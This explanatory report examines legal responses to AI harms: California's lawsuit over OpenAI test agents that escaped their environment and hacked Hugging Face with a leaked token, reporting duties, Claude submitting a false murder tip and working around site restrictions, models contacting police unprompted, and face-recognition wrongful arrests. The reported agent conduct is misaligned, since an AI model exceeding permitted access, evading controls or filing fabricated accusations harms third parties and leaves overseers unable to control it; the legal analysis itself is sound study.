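|---|---|---|
| Its agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's own report and the METR and Redwood researchers' report | Accepts it |
| It lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI told it so; OpenAI had made 27 incidents public | Has not published a full list |
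| It missed or ignored warnings | California's account of alerts on 26 May and 27 June and an outage on 4 July | Accepts that some early signals should have led to an earlier response |
| It misled the public about its monitoring | OpenAI has admitted that it lacked monitoring its own researchers considered important | Has not accepted that it misled anyone |
| It obstructed the investigation | California's description of the replies it received | Says it has engaged constructively |

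Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The 80 incidents are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of agents, and International Business Times UK points out that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of them may have harmed no one outside the company. Still, the gap between 80 and 27 supports the state's complaint that the public has seen only part of the record.

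California also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Clubic reports that OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards used in its public models so that it could measure what the agents could do. California says this called for stricter isolation, and that OpenAI has admitted the missing safeguards could have limited the attack. Testing resumed on 7 July after the outage, allegedly without closer monitoring.

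California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger. For a company of OpenAI's size, orders about testing would probably matter more than the money.

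OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The fact that other laboratories have the same problem might count against a claim that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI told the public something untrue.

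The court had not ruled by 22 November, when Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter. Reuters covered the newsletter in *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No later filing is publicly known.

### Why the case is civil

A person who did what the agents did to Hugging Face would probably face prosecution. The main difficulty in prosecuting OpenAI or its staff is *mens rea*, the mental element of the crime.

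The principal US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. California's statute requires that the person access it knowingly. In England and Wales, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise intentional attacks on information systems. On the public evidence, no human at OpenAI decided to enter Hugging Face's servers or knew about the intrusion at the time.

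During the attack, one agent noted that it was targeting a third party with a leaked access token, perhaps outside the permitted scope, according to Clubic. If an employee had written that, it would be excellent evidence of knowledge. But criminal law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person, so the agent's note can't by itself establish the mental element of the offence. It could help prove what an employee knew if someone had read it during the attack, but California alleges that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its agents' reasoning live during training.

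This gives companies a reason not to read what their agents write, because reading it may give them the knowledge required for criminal liability. The American doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this by treating people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But a company that merely fails to keep up with a large volume of logs isn't deliberately avoiding them.

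In a civil case, the state has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, and it can win an Unfair Competition claim without proving that anyone meant to hack. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 29 September a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a California court to bar OpenAI from accessing systems without authorisation. The group relies partly on California's hacking statute, so it may still have to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It also cites AB 316, a California law that prevents defendants from arguing that their AI caused the harm on its own, but this doesn't prove what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

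### Four routes to criminal liability

The easiest case is a person using an agent as a tool. Under US federal law, a person who wilfully causes a criminal act is punishable as if they had done it themselves, so a fraudster who tells an agent to break into a bank is as liable as one who types the commands. Proving what the person wanted is harder. The credit controller's "whatever it takes" could be a coded order or just impatience, and a careful criminal would have good reason to be that vague.

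OpenAI's staff told their agents to hack, but the permitted targets were part of a test. Criminal law can sometimes transfer a person's intent from the intended victim to the actual one, as when a gunman misses and hits a bystander. It can't easily do that here because attacking the test targets was lawful, so there was no guilty intent to transfer.

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Someone at OpenAI would naturally be called reckless if they saw the alleged warnings, understood that an agent might attack a third party and restarted the tests anyway. But a prosecutor could prove all of this and still have no hacking offence to charge. The American statute covers reckless damage only where the access itself was intentional. English law has an offence of recklessly impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

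Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, doesn't require anyone to have noticed the risk. Criminal courts mostly punish it when someone has died or been seriously injured. After the fatal crash of Uber's self-driving test car in 2018, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. They charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, with negligent homicide, and she eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture. People who supervise AI agents have reason to worry about that outcome, because the nearest human is often the easiest to charge.

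The remaining option is to prosecute the company for its own fault. Under US federal law, a company is usually guilty because an employee committed a crime at work, partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the prosecutor still has to find a guilty human. In 1987, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to add together what several employees knew, but courts have been reluctant to establish intent the same way. In England, a company can commit corporate manslaughter through a gross failure in how its senior managers organise its activities, even if no individual is guilty. That offence fits a company that ran dangerous agents badly, but it applies only when somebody dies.

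Legislators could create a similar offence for operating powerful agents without reasonable controls. This would spare prosecutors from having to prove a guilty mind, but courts would have to decide which controls are reasonable in a field where, according to OpenAI, every major laboratory has had trouble. The threat of prosecution might also make companies less willing to publish reports like those of August.

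### Criminal inquiries into AI developers

Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI. The bureau declined to comment, and Satter and colleagues couldn't establish whether it had opened an investigation. No authority has publicly confirmed a criminal inquiry into OpenAI over the intrusion.

Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, over a matter separate from the intrusion. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, is investigating whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave before a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died. Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026) reports that the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about ammunition, a gun's power at close range and when the student union would be busiest. The state demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm, and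 records of how it cooperates with police.

The legal theory is that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime in Florida counts as a principal. Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". But ChatGPT is not a person, and aiding a crime requires intending that it take place, so a prosecutor would have to find that intention in someone at OpenAI. The case is easier in one respect than a prosecution for the Hugging Face attack, because there is a human suspect whose crime the company could have aided.

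By 9 September Uthmeier was calling for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to the News Service of Florida's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may just want tougher law, but the proposal suggests some doubt about whether existing law applies to OpenAI. No charges against the company have become public.

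Florida also filed a civil case against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. On 28 September Uthmeier asked the judge in that case to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). A civil judge can grant such an order long before a prosecutor could prove a crime.

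### Duties to report an incident

An investigation of this kind can start only when somebody outside the company hears of the harm. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, could require a developer to tell the authorities. The AI Act has separate reporting duties for AI systems in high-risk uses (Article 73) and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55).

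| | AI Act, Article 73 | AI Act, Article 55 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The provider of a high-risk AI system on the EU market | The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer of a frontier model (trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) |
| To whom | The national market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
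| Trigger | A serious incident: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | A serious incident, on the same definition | Stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control, causing death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk |
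| Deadline | 15 days after learning of it; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| In force | Has little effect until the high-risk rules start, in December 2027 and August 2028 | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face even if the high-risk rules had been in force. A hacking test inside a laboratory isn't a high-risk product on the EU market, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release. Article 55 fits better, but somebody would have to decide whether the damage to Hugging Face counted as serious harm to property.

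SB 53 also has a high threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and nobody died or was injured in this case. The best argument for a duty to report is that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The law's reporting category for deception excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability rather than deception, but the state would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. California brought neither of its two claims directly under SB 53.

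Both 15-day limits also start only when the company becomes aware of the incident. If OpenAI discovered the July attack on 18 July, it would have had until 2 August to report it under SB 53, and it announced the attack publicly on 21 July, well before that deadline. In the RubyGems case, employees reportedly didn't know their agents were responsible until outsiders told them, so the 15 days wouldn't have started until then. Companies therefore need a duty to monitor their agents as well as a duty to report.

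SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it hasn't been easy to enforce. In February a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the watchdog had misread its framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Companies write these frameworks themselves, which gives them some control over what counts as a breach.

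Under Article 73, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and the fifteen attorneys general had to ask for preservation by letter.

### Proposals for an independent investigation body

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents, can compel evidence and publishes the probable cause, but doesn't punish anyone. US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives manufacturers less reason to hide information. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a similar National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016.

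The Hugging Face case is a good argument for a permanent investigative body with a legal right of entry. The METR and Redwood researchers produced the best independent account, but they depended on OpenAI's invitation. A permanent body could have copied the transcripts in July, returned when the May probing came to light, and asked other laboratories whether they had similar cases. Hugging Face could also have reported the attack to it before anyone knew which agent was responsible.

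One objection is that AI incidents are too numerous and too varied. OpenAI alone reported more than 80 losses of control, and most of them may resemble ordinary software faults more than plane crashes. A board would have to choose its cases, as the NTSB does with road accidents. Another objection is that most of the people who understand these models work for the companies that build them. Aviation investigators already rely on manufacturers' engineers for technical help but draw the conclusions themselves. An AI vendor, however, can change or delete the model under investigation, so investigators would need their own copy from the start.

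The nearest American precedent is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022 with members from public agencies and private companies. It published a severe report on Microsoft's security failures, although it had no power to issue subpoenas. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were studying a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks. A new board without its own basis in law could end the same way.

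Prosecutors might object that a no-blame investigation hinders a criminal one. People speak freely to accident investigators partly because they don't expect the police to read what they say. After a 2015 air show crash at Shoreham in England, the High Court let the police have cockpit footage but not the pilot's statements to investigators. The same division could work for AI, with the police receiving the logs but not the engineers' interviews.

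Deciding who leads the investigation would be harder. When the US attorney general concludes that a transport accident may have resulted from an intentional criminal act, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI. This rule works if investigators can tell early whether a person intended the harm. When an AI agent caused the harm, they may have to finish most of the investigation before they can tell.

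## How a machine's tip or match becomes grounds for an arrest

When an AI agent causes harm, police may struggle to find a person to hold responsible. Software can also lead police to suspect someone who did nothing. Detectives receive its output mainly as tips, which arrive unrequested, or as matches, which come from searches an officer runs. Neither has legal force of its own, so an officer acting on one must still meet the usual threshold for a stop or an arrest.

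### A false tip about a Philadelphia murder

At 11:27 pm on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper AI models, submitted a tip about an unsolved homicide to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site run by the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote "I recall seeing someone matching the description", placed this person near the street named on the page, and included a request for the police to get in touch. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the page described no suspect and that Claude left the contact fields blank.

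Anthropic had told Claude to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They didn't prohibit submitting forms, and sending a tip is an obvious example task on a page with a tip form.

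The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to homicide investigators. The police haven't explained why. The filter may have flagged it because the contact fields were blank, in which case a false tip with a phone number might have got through.

Anthropic found the submission on 28 September. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the company then stopped the automated tests and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company has since stopped some evaluations, moved others offline, and restricted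 what its models can do with some web tools.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't otherwise finish a task. That doesn't seem to explain the tip, because Claude faced no restriction, and a gap in the instructions is a more likely cause.

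Claude's tip didn't describe anyone, so it couldn't have justified a stop even if a detective had read it. Even a tip that accurately describes someone may not be enough. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Police searched him there and found one. The US Supreme Court still held the search unlawful, because the tip showed only that the caller could describe the man, not that the caller knew of a crime.

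A more serious risk is that one agent could send 20 versions of the same tip under 20 names. Detectives reasonably give more weight to an accusation when several people make it independently, so the police would need to establish that the tips came from different people before treating them as support for each other.

### When an AI company reports its users

Nobody at Anthropic decided to send the Philadelphia tip, but companies also report users to the police deliberately. In the process OpenAI described in August 2025, automated systems pick out conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and a small team reads them. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company may refer the case to the police.

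On 10 February 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home and six people at the secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports the province's allegations that reviewers found a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leaders declined because the case did not meet a higher threshold for "credible and imminent" threats. OpenAI closed the account, and Van Rootselaar continued using a second one.

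OpenAI accepts that its staff flagged the behaviour but didn't go to the police, and Altman apologised in April, according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). A victim's mother says 12 employees argued for contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 21 September, claiming negligence, a defective product and aiding and abetting a mass shooting. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the deaths.

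Whether that is true depends partly on what the shooter wrote, which the public hasn't seen. OpenAI gave the conversations to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack but refused to show them to the province, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers or the leaders judged them better. But requiring a threat to be imminent looks like a mistake whatever the conversations contain. It excludes an attack that is still eight months away, when the police have the most time to prevent it. Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had revised its criteria and would now refer such an account.

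OpenAI also had legal grounds to report. Its privacy policy for users outside the United States and the EU allowed it to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. Both leave the choice to the company, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety. How far this requirement covers chatbots is unsettled.

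A lower threshold would produce more false reports. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and ten of them are planning a killing. If the company's screening catches nine of the ten and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 other users, the police receive nine correct reports and about 1,000 false ones. One reason for such errors, according to O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, is that planning a murder can look much like writing a murder mystery.

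The people in those 1,000 reports can suffer harm. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor, and Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse. The New York Times reported that police obtained warrants for his data and then concluded that he had done nothing wrong, but that Google still refused to restore his account.

Preventing nine killings might justify 1,000 phone calls or brief visits, but 1,000 armed raids would be much harder to defend, and some could end in deaths. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends on what the police will do with a report. A company that passes on weak warnings needs to tell the police how weak they are.

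Some models have also reported wrongdoing without a company deciding to. In tests in 2025, Claude 4 sometimes emailed the media and law enforcement when researchers gave it tools, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction such as "take initiative". BGR quotes a clarification that this doesn't happen in normal use. If it did, the police would receive the accusation before anyone had read the conversation. Human review is the main difference between a considered company report and the Philadelphia tip.

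### When a company's search counts as a police search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company doesn't need a warrant to read its users' conversations unless it is acting as an instrument of the government. To decide whether it is, US courts ask whether officials knew about or encouraged the search, and whether the company was mainly trying to help them or had its own purposes, such as keeping its service safe.

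In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), private railways tested their workers for drugs under federal rules. Some of the rules permitted tests without requiring them, but the Supreme Court still treated those tests as government searches because the government had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that it wanted the results. By the same reasoning, the police would probably need a warrant to ask OpenAI to monitor a particular user.

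A duty to report has generally not had this effect. Federal law requires providers to report child abuse images they find, but not to look for them. A law that forced AI companies to scan every conversation for threats would be more vulnerable to challenge.

The police may also repeat a private search without a warrant, but not extend it. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look inside without a warrant because the employees had already seen what was there. If OpenAI's reviewers read ten pages of a conversation and send them to the police, an officer can read those pages but would normally need a warrant to search the rest of the account.

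The law is less clear when only software has examined the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software found that four email attachments had the same digital fingerprints as known child abuse images. No Google employee opened the attachments, but an investigator did, without a warrant. A federal appeals court in California held that opening them went beyond Google's search. Two other appeals courts have allowed similar searches, partly because a fingerprint match is almost certain to be right. A program's judgement that a conversation sounds threatening is much less certain, so those two courts' reasoning may not extend to it.

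English law has no equivalent doctrine. A judge there can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair, and data protection law lets companies disclose personal data to prevent crime.

A lawful report still has to contain enough to justify an arrest. A judge can read the threat in the user's own words if the company sends the conversation, but has to decide how far to trust the software if the company sends only a name and a risk score. Face recognition raises the same problem.

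### From a face to a name

A typical face search after a crime has six steps:

1. An officer chooses an image of the unknown person, called the probe. It may come from a security camera, a phone or an identity card.
2. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Training adjusts the software so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists.
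3. It compares this template with the template of every face in the database and calculates a similarity score for each pair. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as directions in space, which is 1 if they point the same way.
4. It returns the highest-scoring faces as a ranked list of candidates. Some systems return only those above a threshold, and others always return a fixed number, even if the culprit isn't in the database.
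5. A person compares the candidates with the probe and picks one or rejects them all.
6. Investigators look for other evidence that the candidate committed the crime. If they find enough, they arrest the candidate or ask a judge for a warrant.

The result of a face recognition search depends heavily on the probe, the image that police submit. Researchers at Georgetown University reported in 2019 that New York detectives who had a blurred picture of a beer thief searched instead with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, because a detective thought the thief looked like him.

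A similarity score of 85% measures how alike two faces are on the software vendor's own scale. It is easy to misread as an 85% chance that the faces belong to the same person, but that chance also depends on how likely the culprit was to be in the database.

### What a match is worth

Suppose a search returns the culprit 90% of the time when he is in the database. When he is absent, it returns an innocent lookalike 10% of the time and nobody the rest of the time. If *p* is the probability that he is in the database, the probability that a returned candidate is right is

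0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

For 1,000 searches, that gives:

| Probability that the culprit is in the database | Right candidates | Wrong candidates | Chance that a candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 0.30 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The software and its error rates are the same in both rows. The first row might describe a tourist town where most thieves come from elsewhere, and the second a neighbourhood where the police have already photographed many of the local burglars.

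The sum assumes that each search returns at most one candidate, and that a search for someone in the database returns either that person or nobody. If every miss produced a lookalike instead, the figures would fall to 31% and 73%. It also assumes the error rates are the same for every image and every person, and that the police know *p*, which they rarely do. A bigger database is more likely to include the culprit but also contains more lookalikes, so it isn't necessarily better. The sum also leaves out the human comparison in step five, which could remove some wrong candidates. The next section covers experiments on how well people do this.

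### Error rates for different groups

The 10% false-match rate in the example is realistic for some people. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that British police used to search their national database, and the Home Office published the results in December 2025. Among searches for people who were not in the database, the share that returned a wrong candidate varied greatly when the match threshold was set low.

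| Group | Searches that returned a wrong candidate |
|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% |
| Asian people | 4.0% |
| Black people | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

If these rates replace the 10% in the formula, and the culprit has a 5% chance of being in the database, a returned candidate is the culprit about 99% of the time for white people and about 32% of the time for black women. This assumes the software is equally good at finding culprits from both groups.

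A higher threshold reduces false matches but also loses leads. When police chiefs raised it to reduce the disparity, the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the change. The Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a replacement algorithm, in which independent tests had found no statistically significant bias, and would try it out in 2026.

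In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that vendors submit and updates its results as new versions arrive. Its main study of demographic differences, in 2019, covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million images. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. In searches of a database, Black women had the highest rates of false matches, but some algorithms showed little difference between groups.

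The best algorithms have improved greatly since then, but not all US police forces use them. NIST also tests mostly on mugshots, visa photographs and similar images, which are clearer than shop security footage. There is no official figure for how often US police searches on images from real cases return the wrong person.

### Where the wrongful arrests went wrong

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has identified at least 15 people US police have arrested since 2019 because of bad face recognition results, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which studies police use of technology, counts at least 16. Most of the known victims are Black. The true number is probably higher, since an ACLU lawyer says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording that they used AI (Attack of the Fanboy, *How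 did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*).

Robert Williams was the first person publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a face recognition match. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit, and the Michigan State Police ran a face recognition search on a frame from the security video. The search returned 243 candidates, and an analyst chose the ninth, Williams's old driving licence photograph, as the best match. The resulting report carried a warning that it was only an investigative lead and not probable cause. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The analyst made the first mistake, but the line-up was the more serious failure because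 it seemed to provide new evidence when the contractor was only comparing photographs with the same video.

The ACLU explains the problem with such line-ups in its lawsuit for Robert Dillon, another man whom police wrongly arrested. The software chooses an innocent candidate because he looks like the culprit. The police then surround his photograph with pictures of people who look like him, but not necessarily like the culprit. A witness who picks the face most like the culprit's will tend to pick the person the software chose.

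A line-up also failed in the case of Jalil Richardson. In April 2025 someone sold a stolen car in a grocery store car park in Jacksonville, Florida. Face recognition software rated Richardson an 85% match. He lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and time cards showed he was at work during the sale. Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a line-up for the witness and the witness's brother. Richardson spent 86 days in jail, and says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition was the deciding factor.

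In Dillon's own case, police mistook a list of possible matches for an identification, according to his complaint. A man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023, and a search of grainy footage listed Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, among the candidates. The suspect was supposed to be a regular customer, which the officer allegedly overlooked. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* also reports the allegation that the officer left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant application, which would have kept the judge from weighing it.

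The error in Angela Lipps's case began with the image. In spring 2025 a woman used fake identity cards to steal from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police ran a photograph from one of the cards through Clearview AI's software, which returned a social media picture of Lipps, who lived about 1,200 miles away in Tennessee. Fargo's then police chief later admitted that officers had wrongly believed the software had also analysed the banks' security footage, according to Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026). He also pointed out that the person pictured on a fake card is not necessarily the person who used it. If the thief had put a copy of Lipps's picture on the card, the software could have identified her correctly and the arrest would still have been wrong.

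Lipps's lawsuit says that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the footage. Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in custody before bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee. The neighbouring West Fargo police had seen the same match from the same software but declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. The software therefore can't explain why only one department pursued her.

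In 2024, police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a detective in Florence, Kentucky, ran a face recognition search. Vizcay Osorio later showed that he hadn't been at the bank. He says the search for further evidence failed because the detective didn't properly verify his identity. The department's policy already treated face recognition only as a source of leads.

The United Kingdom has had such cases too. In England, face recognition wrongly flagged a man in a burglary investigation. In another case, in February 2024, London police stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to prevent knife crime, after live face recognition mistook him for a wanted man. They let him go after about half an hour. An officer could check his identity on the spot, which the American police in the other cases didn't do before making an arrest.

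### Whether a match alone can be probable cause

In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The ruling doesn't bind other courts. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so a fuller account of the investigation could still change the outcome.

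The best precedent for the other side is *Florida v. Harris* (2013), in which a police dog signalled that it smelled drugs at the door of a truck. Florida's highest court had required the police to produce records of how often the dog was wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected any such fixed requirement. If a dog has passed a test in controlled conditions, a judge can presume that its signal provides probable cause for a search, unless the defendant gives reasons to doubt it. By analogy, an algorithm that has done well in NIST's tests should count as reliable.

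The analogy is weak in several ways. A dog usually sniffs one car that an officer has already stopped for another reason, while a face search picks the closest face out of millions. The dog's signal leads to a search that soon shows whether it was right, but Lipps was in jail for months before anyone checked the match. The Supreme Court also discounted false alarms in the field because the dog may have smelled traces of drugs that someone had since removed, and no similar explanation makes a wrong face match partly right.

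An algorithm's match could also be compared to an informant's tip. Since *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), judges have weighed how an informant knows something, how truthful the informant is and what the police have confirmed. Tests can show how reliable an algorithm is in general, but nobody can question it about its basis for linking a particular man to a robbery. Confirming details about him may not help much either. If police find that he is about 30 and has a beard, like the culprit, they have learned little, because the software chose him for looking like the culprit.

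The comparison with eyewitnesses is more favourable to the software. American courts often accept one witness's identification as probable cause, although people are poor at recognising strangers. If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes, it seems odd to trust only the witness. But a witness was at the scene, and an officer can ask about the light, the distance and what the culprit did, whereas the software searches millions of faces for the most similar one.

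Legal scholars disagree about how much statistical accuracy should count. Max Minzner (2009), in *Putting Probability Back into Probable Cause*, argued that judges should consider how often an officer or a type of evidence has proved right. Ric Simmons (2016), in *Quantifying Criminal Procedure*, would let judges rely on algorithms when deciding whether the police had enough suspicion, as long as the algorithms are transparent and don't use forbidden factors such as race. Neither wrote specifically about face searches, but their approach would strongly support giving weight to a well-tested match.

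Michael Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, replied that an algorithm uses only the data it receives, while the law requires an officer to consider all the circumstances. An algorithm could give Richardson a high score without any data on his time cards. In *Plausible Cause* (2017), Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued that police need to be able to explain why they suspect someone, and that an unexplained prediction isn't enough, however accurate. T. J. Benedict (2022), in *The Computer Got It Wrong*, concluded that a face recognition match shouldn't provide probable cause by itself.

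The Supreme Court has never required suspicion to exceed 50%, so the base-rate calculation doesn't settle the dispute. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car carrying three men, and none of them said whose it was. The Court held that the police could arrest all three. A candidate with a 32% chance of guilt is in roughly the same position as one of three equally likely suspects. But the men in *Pringle* were in the car with the drugs, and the Court thought they might all be involved, whereas a wrongly matched candidate is connected to the crime only by his face.

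The better argument for requiring more evidence is that gathering it takes little work. Richardson's time cards, Lipps's bank records and Osorio's alibi all existed before the arrests, and a detective could have asked for them. Until someone has made such a check, a match is enough reason to interview a person but not to jail them.

### Rules that require other evidence

Several jurisdictions have stopped waiting for the courts to decide.

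| Where | Rule |
|---|---|
| Virginia | Police can't use a match to establish probable cause in a warrant application, though a defendant can use one as evidence of innocence |
| Maryland | A match can't be the only basis for probable cause; police need further evidence that they obtained independently |
| Washington, Colorado, Alabama | A match can't be the only basis for probable cause |
| Detroit (police policy) | No arrest on a match alone, or on a match and a line-up that came directly from it |
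| England and Wales | No special statute; the arresting officer must personally suspect the person, on reasonable grounds, and the arrest must be necessary |
| European Union | Authorities can't take a decision that harms someone legally on a match alone; the rule already covers live face recognition and will cover searches of recorded images from December 2027 |

English courts describe suspicion as a state of conjecture where proof is lacking, and a good match could meet that standard. The arrest must also be necessary, which gives some protection, since an officer who could invite the person to an interview may not need to arrest him.

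Police policies are easier to ignore than statutes. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* notes that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota prohibited officers from relying solely on a match, but the Fargo police sought the warrant for Lipps. Discussing Dillon's case, the sheriff in Jacksonville, Florida, said that if an officer offered a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". His agency's investigation of Richardson became public the following year.

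The rules also depend on what counts as independent evidence. Suppose a candidate has a 32% chance of being the culprit, and a witness would pick the true culprit from a line-up 80% of the time and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. If the witness picks the candidate, the chance rises only to about 39%. If the police instead find phone records placing him near the crime, and such records are ten times as likely for the culprit as for an innocent candidate, the chance rises to about 83%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Detroit's rule is stricter than one that requires only some evidence besides the match.

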